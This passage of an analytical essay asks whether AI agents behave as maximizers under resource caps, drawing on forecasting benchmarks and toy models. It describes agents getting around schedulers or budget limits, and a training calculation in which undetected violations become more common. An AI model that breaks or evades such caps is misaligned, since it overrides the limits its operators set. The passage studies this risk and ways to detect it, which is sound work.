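He supports this with an imaginary environment called Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where an agent can count sheep but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that agents would tend to enter it over any other option, so designers could make them safe by telling them about it. If we doubt that a clever agent would fall for this, we should also doubt that we can predict whether it will resist shutdown by counting states. By the same reasoning, the number of plans that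 a higher cap would add is little evidence of whether the agent wants them, which depends on whether one of them is better by the agent's own standards.

However, Thorstad mainly disputes the claim that agents will seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. A cap can fail through much smaller violations, such as running 20 GPU-hours over budget. That is more like the occasional bending of scruples he admits to than like robbing a bank.

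Thorstad's evidence from language models is also limited. He told GPT-4o to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model could recognize an unacceptable plan when someone described it, but not how an agent would behave near the end of a long task if nobody had asked about such a plan.

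### Obstacles on long jobs

The opposing argument starts from what it takes to finish a long job. Over several weeks, an agent will meet obstacles that nobody foresaw, such as a corrupt dataset or a training method that fails halfway. To finish reliably, it has to notice each obstacle, find a way around it and keep working toward the same result. From the outside, this looks like wanting the result, whatever is happening inside the system. On this view, earlier models were bad at long tasks for the same reason they showed little sign of wanting anything, and we should expect both to change together.

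A scheduler that stops the research agent just short of 75 per cent accuracy is then one more obstacle. The skills the agent uses to recover from a corrupt dataset, such as diagnosing the problem and trying alternatives, could also help it get past the scheduler.

A second step in the argument is that a system may pursue something other than what its trainers rewarded. Evolution selected humans for having descendants, but people want good food and company, and many use contraception. Likewise, an agent trained on tasks with budgets might pursue something that merely coincided with staying within budget during training.

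One reply is that an agent can be persistent within a narrow scope. A chess program pursues checkmate whatever its opponent plays, but it won't stop anyone from knocking over the board, because it considers only legal moves. The research agent could be just as persistent in choosing among plans that use 100 hours, without ever considering how to get more. But a programmer fixed the chess program's list of moves. The research agent can write code and send email, which lets it ask an administrator for more hours, so training or enforcement has to limit its scope.

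Persistence is also different from maximizing. An agent that works past every obstacle until its model scores 75 per cent in testing, and then stops, has a reason to resist a cap that would keep it from reaching 75, but no reason to use the remaining hours. The argument from long tasks supports the worry that agents will disable caps that are too tight for the job, but gives much less support to the idea that they will use up a generous budget resolving ever smaller doubts.

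### Forecasting what a task will cost

To divide a budget as a maximizer would, an agent needs a reasonable idea of how much of it each plan would use. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five models could estimate this on four kinds of task: Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets; questions that took several web searches; software problems from SWE-bench; and managing a simulated warehouse for 24 weeks within limits on money, time and space. Each model first worked without a budget constraint. The researchers then replayed its run to it one turn at a time, and after each turn asked it to give a range for the resources it still needed or say that it could no longer finish.

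On SWE-bench, each model made 64 runs of at most 160 turns. The last column covers only successful runs.

| Model | Tasks solved | Average turns | Forecast ranges that contained the true cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.9% | 12 | 30.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 68.8% | 21 | 22.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.8% | 37 | 23.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 57.8% | 22 | 44.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 33.3% | 63 | 6.5% |

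The model that solved the most problems used the fewest turns, and the model that solved the fewest problems used the most turns. Opus 4.7 solved more problems than GPT-5.2 Instant but was worse at forecasting its costs.

The models were mostly too optimistic. In all 20 combinations of model and task, they underestimated the remaining cost more often than they overestimated it. In failed runs, they rated the task feasible more than 70 per cent of the time after using 60 per cent of the budget, and that share fell sharply only in the last fifth of the run. A research agent with the same bias, given 100 hours for a task it could not finish in that time, would keep predicting success until about hour 80.

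Lin and colleagues calculated that stopping each run as soon as the model said it could not finish would have saved between 28 and 64 per cent of the tokens in failed runs, depending on the model, and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The models could often recognize a hopeless run when asked, though usually late.

A maximizer can have good reason to continue a nearly hopeless run. If it loses nothing by using more tokens, even a tiny chance of success makes continuing worthwhile. An agent with optimistic forecasts can also be a maximizer, since it can pick the plan that is best by its own wrong estimates, but those estimates make it hard to plan around a cap. Suppose the research agent has 40 hours left and starts a method that it thinks will take 35 but that really takes 50. It reaches the limit with nothing to hand over, even though it never meant to exceed its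 budget. An operator who sees only the overrun could easily mistake this forecasting error for a deliberate attempt to do more than the budget allowed.

The models forecast resource use on replayed runs, not under a live cap, so the experiment can't show whether a model that expected to run out would have given up, asked for more or looked for a way around the cap. Training raised a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, from 25.5 per cent accuracy to about 90 per cent at judging whether it could finish a Sokoban puzzle. Even after further training, its forecast ranges contained the actual resource use only 47 per cent of the time. When Lin and colleagues tested three trained forecasters on a different task, the forecasters' scores were only 17 to 36 per cent of their scores on the original task.

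*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026), which shares three authors with *BAGEN*, found something similar for coding tasks. When agents predicted their token use before starting, they got the broad pattern right, but their predictions correlated only weakly to moderately with their actual use. A few runs also used far more tokens than the rest. Most of the cost came from text that the agents read, even when the provider cached text it had already processed, so a cap on only the text that agents wrote would leave most of the cost uncapped.

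### Three kinds of agent and a larger budget

Agents other than maximizers might also use up their whole budget. Suppose the operator asks the research agent for a model worth 20 points, and the agent could be any of three kinds. The first maximizes points whatever the request. The second is task-focused and stops at 20. The third is a poor planner that works as well as the others for 40 hours and then repeats failed runs until the budget is gone. The first two split their hours optimally between cleaning and training, so B useful hours are worth √(5B) points.

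| Cap (hours) | Maximizer: hours used and points | Task-focused agent: hours used and points | Poor planner: hours used and points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50, for 15.8 | 50, for 15.8 | 50, for 14.1 |
| 100 | 100, for 22.4 | 80, for 20 | 100, for 14.1 |
| 200 | 200, for 31.6 | 80, for 20 | 200, for 14.1 |
| 400 | 400, for 44.7 | 80, for 20 | 400, for 14.1 |

The maximizer and the poor planner both use all the hours they get, so hours alone can't tell them apart. But each looser cap in the table raises the maximizer's score, and none raises the poor planner's. The task-focused agent looks the same as the maximizer when the cap is tight, and differs only when the budget exceeds what the task needs.

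In several studies, real agents seem to behave most like the poor planner. The study that introduced BATS found that giving ordinary web-search agents a larger budget of tool calls did not in itself improve their results. The agents soon reached a ceiling, which Liu and colleagues attributed to a lack of budget awareness. Zhang and colleagues gave small models a failing search tool and found that doubling the action limit did not help them either.

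Other results don't fit that description. In *R³-Bench*, extra commands did help models solve programming problems, even though the models rationed them badly. In *PostTrainBench*, agents often stopped before their ten hours were up, even though more time tended to help. A poor planner of the kind in the table would have used all ten hours. These agents behaved as if the task were finished once they had a respectable result, though their instructions set no such standard.

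Token use also depends on how the operator describes the task. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) compared token use under different specifications of coding tasks and found that careful specification cut it substantially on some tasks. A maximizer might also need fewer tokens if it didn't have to work out what the operator wanted, so this result doesn't show whether an agent is a maximizer. But it does give operators a way to reduce token use without a cap. The paper also found that a probe requiring little compute could predict a new task's token use, which would help an operator decide where to set a cap.

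Better evidence would come from varying how much an agent can learn from a test. Suppose a coding agent's only goal is to produce a correct fix, and it has plenty of steps left. In one version, it can run the official test, which settles whether the fix is correct. In the other, it has only a weak test that misses many faults. A maximizer has no reason to continue after passing the official test, but after passing the weak one it should keep looking for faults while that might help. A task-focused agent that treats any passed test as the end of the job would stop in both versions, while a poor planner that habitually rechecks its work would continue in both.

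Researchers have to state the objective before running a test like this, because any single run fits some objective. An agent that stops after three hours, for example, could be maximizing an objective that heavily penalizes a fourth. Until they do, nobody can predict what an agent will do from the claim that it is a maximizer. Even with a stated objective, the result might hold only for one model, prompt and kind of task. A language model can be task-focused when it fixes a bug and much closer to a maximizer when it is prompted to make as much money as possible.

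### What more training on long tasks could change

Current agents may be poor maximizers simply because they plan poorly. Developers now train models on longer tasks, which should improve their planning but can also change how they behave at a resource limit.

Suppose an agent gets around its resource limit in 5 per cent of training runs. It succeeds in 80 per cent of those runs, and in 30 per cent of the runs where it keeps to the limit. In a very simple form of training, developers keep only the successful runs and train the agent to imitate them. If nobody notices the violations, each round of training multiplies the odds of a violation by 80/30. The middle column shows this case, and the last column shows the case where developers detect half of the violations and discard those runs.

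| Rounds of training | Runs that break the limit, none detected | Runs that break the limit, half detected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 12% | 7% |
| 3 | 50% | 11% |
| 5 | 88% | 18% |

The developers selected only for task performance, as Drexler describes, and never rewarded the agent for holding resources. The agent learned to break limits because doing so helped with the task. To make the behavior rarer in this example, developers would have to detect more than 62.5 per cent of the violations, since 0.8 × (1 − 0.625) = 0.3.

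More training on long tasks could make agents either better or worse at respecting caps, depending on what the reward counts and how many violations the developers catch. Both outcomes have some support. OpenAI's model for very long tasks was more persistent when it reached limits than its predecessors were, while training that penalized overspending made small models keep to their budgets much more often.

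An agent that has learned to break limits in this way may not be a maximizer. It may just have a habit of breaking them, in which case it would do so even on a task where extra hours were useless. Training would favour something closer to a maximizer if breaking the limit helped on some tasks and ruined others, because the agents that succeeded most often would be those that could tell which tasks were which and broke the limit only when that helped.
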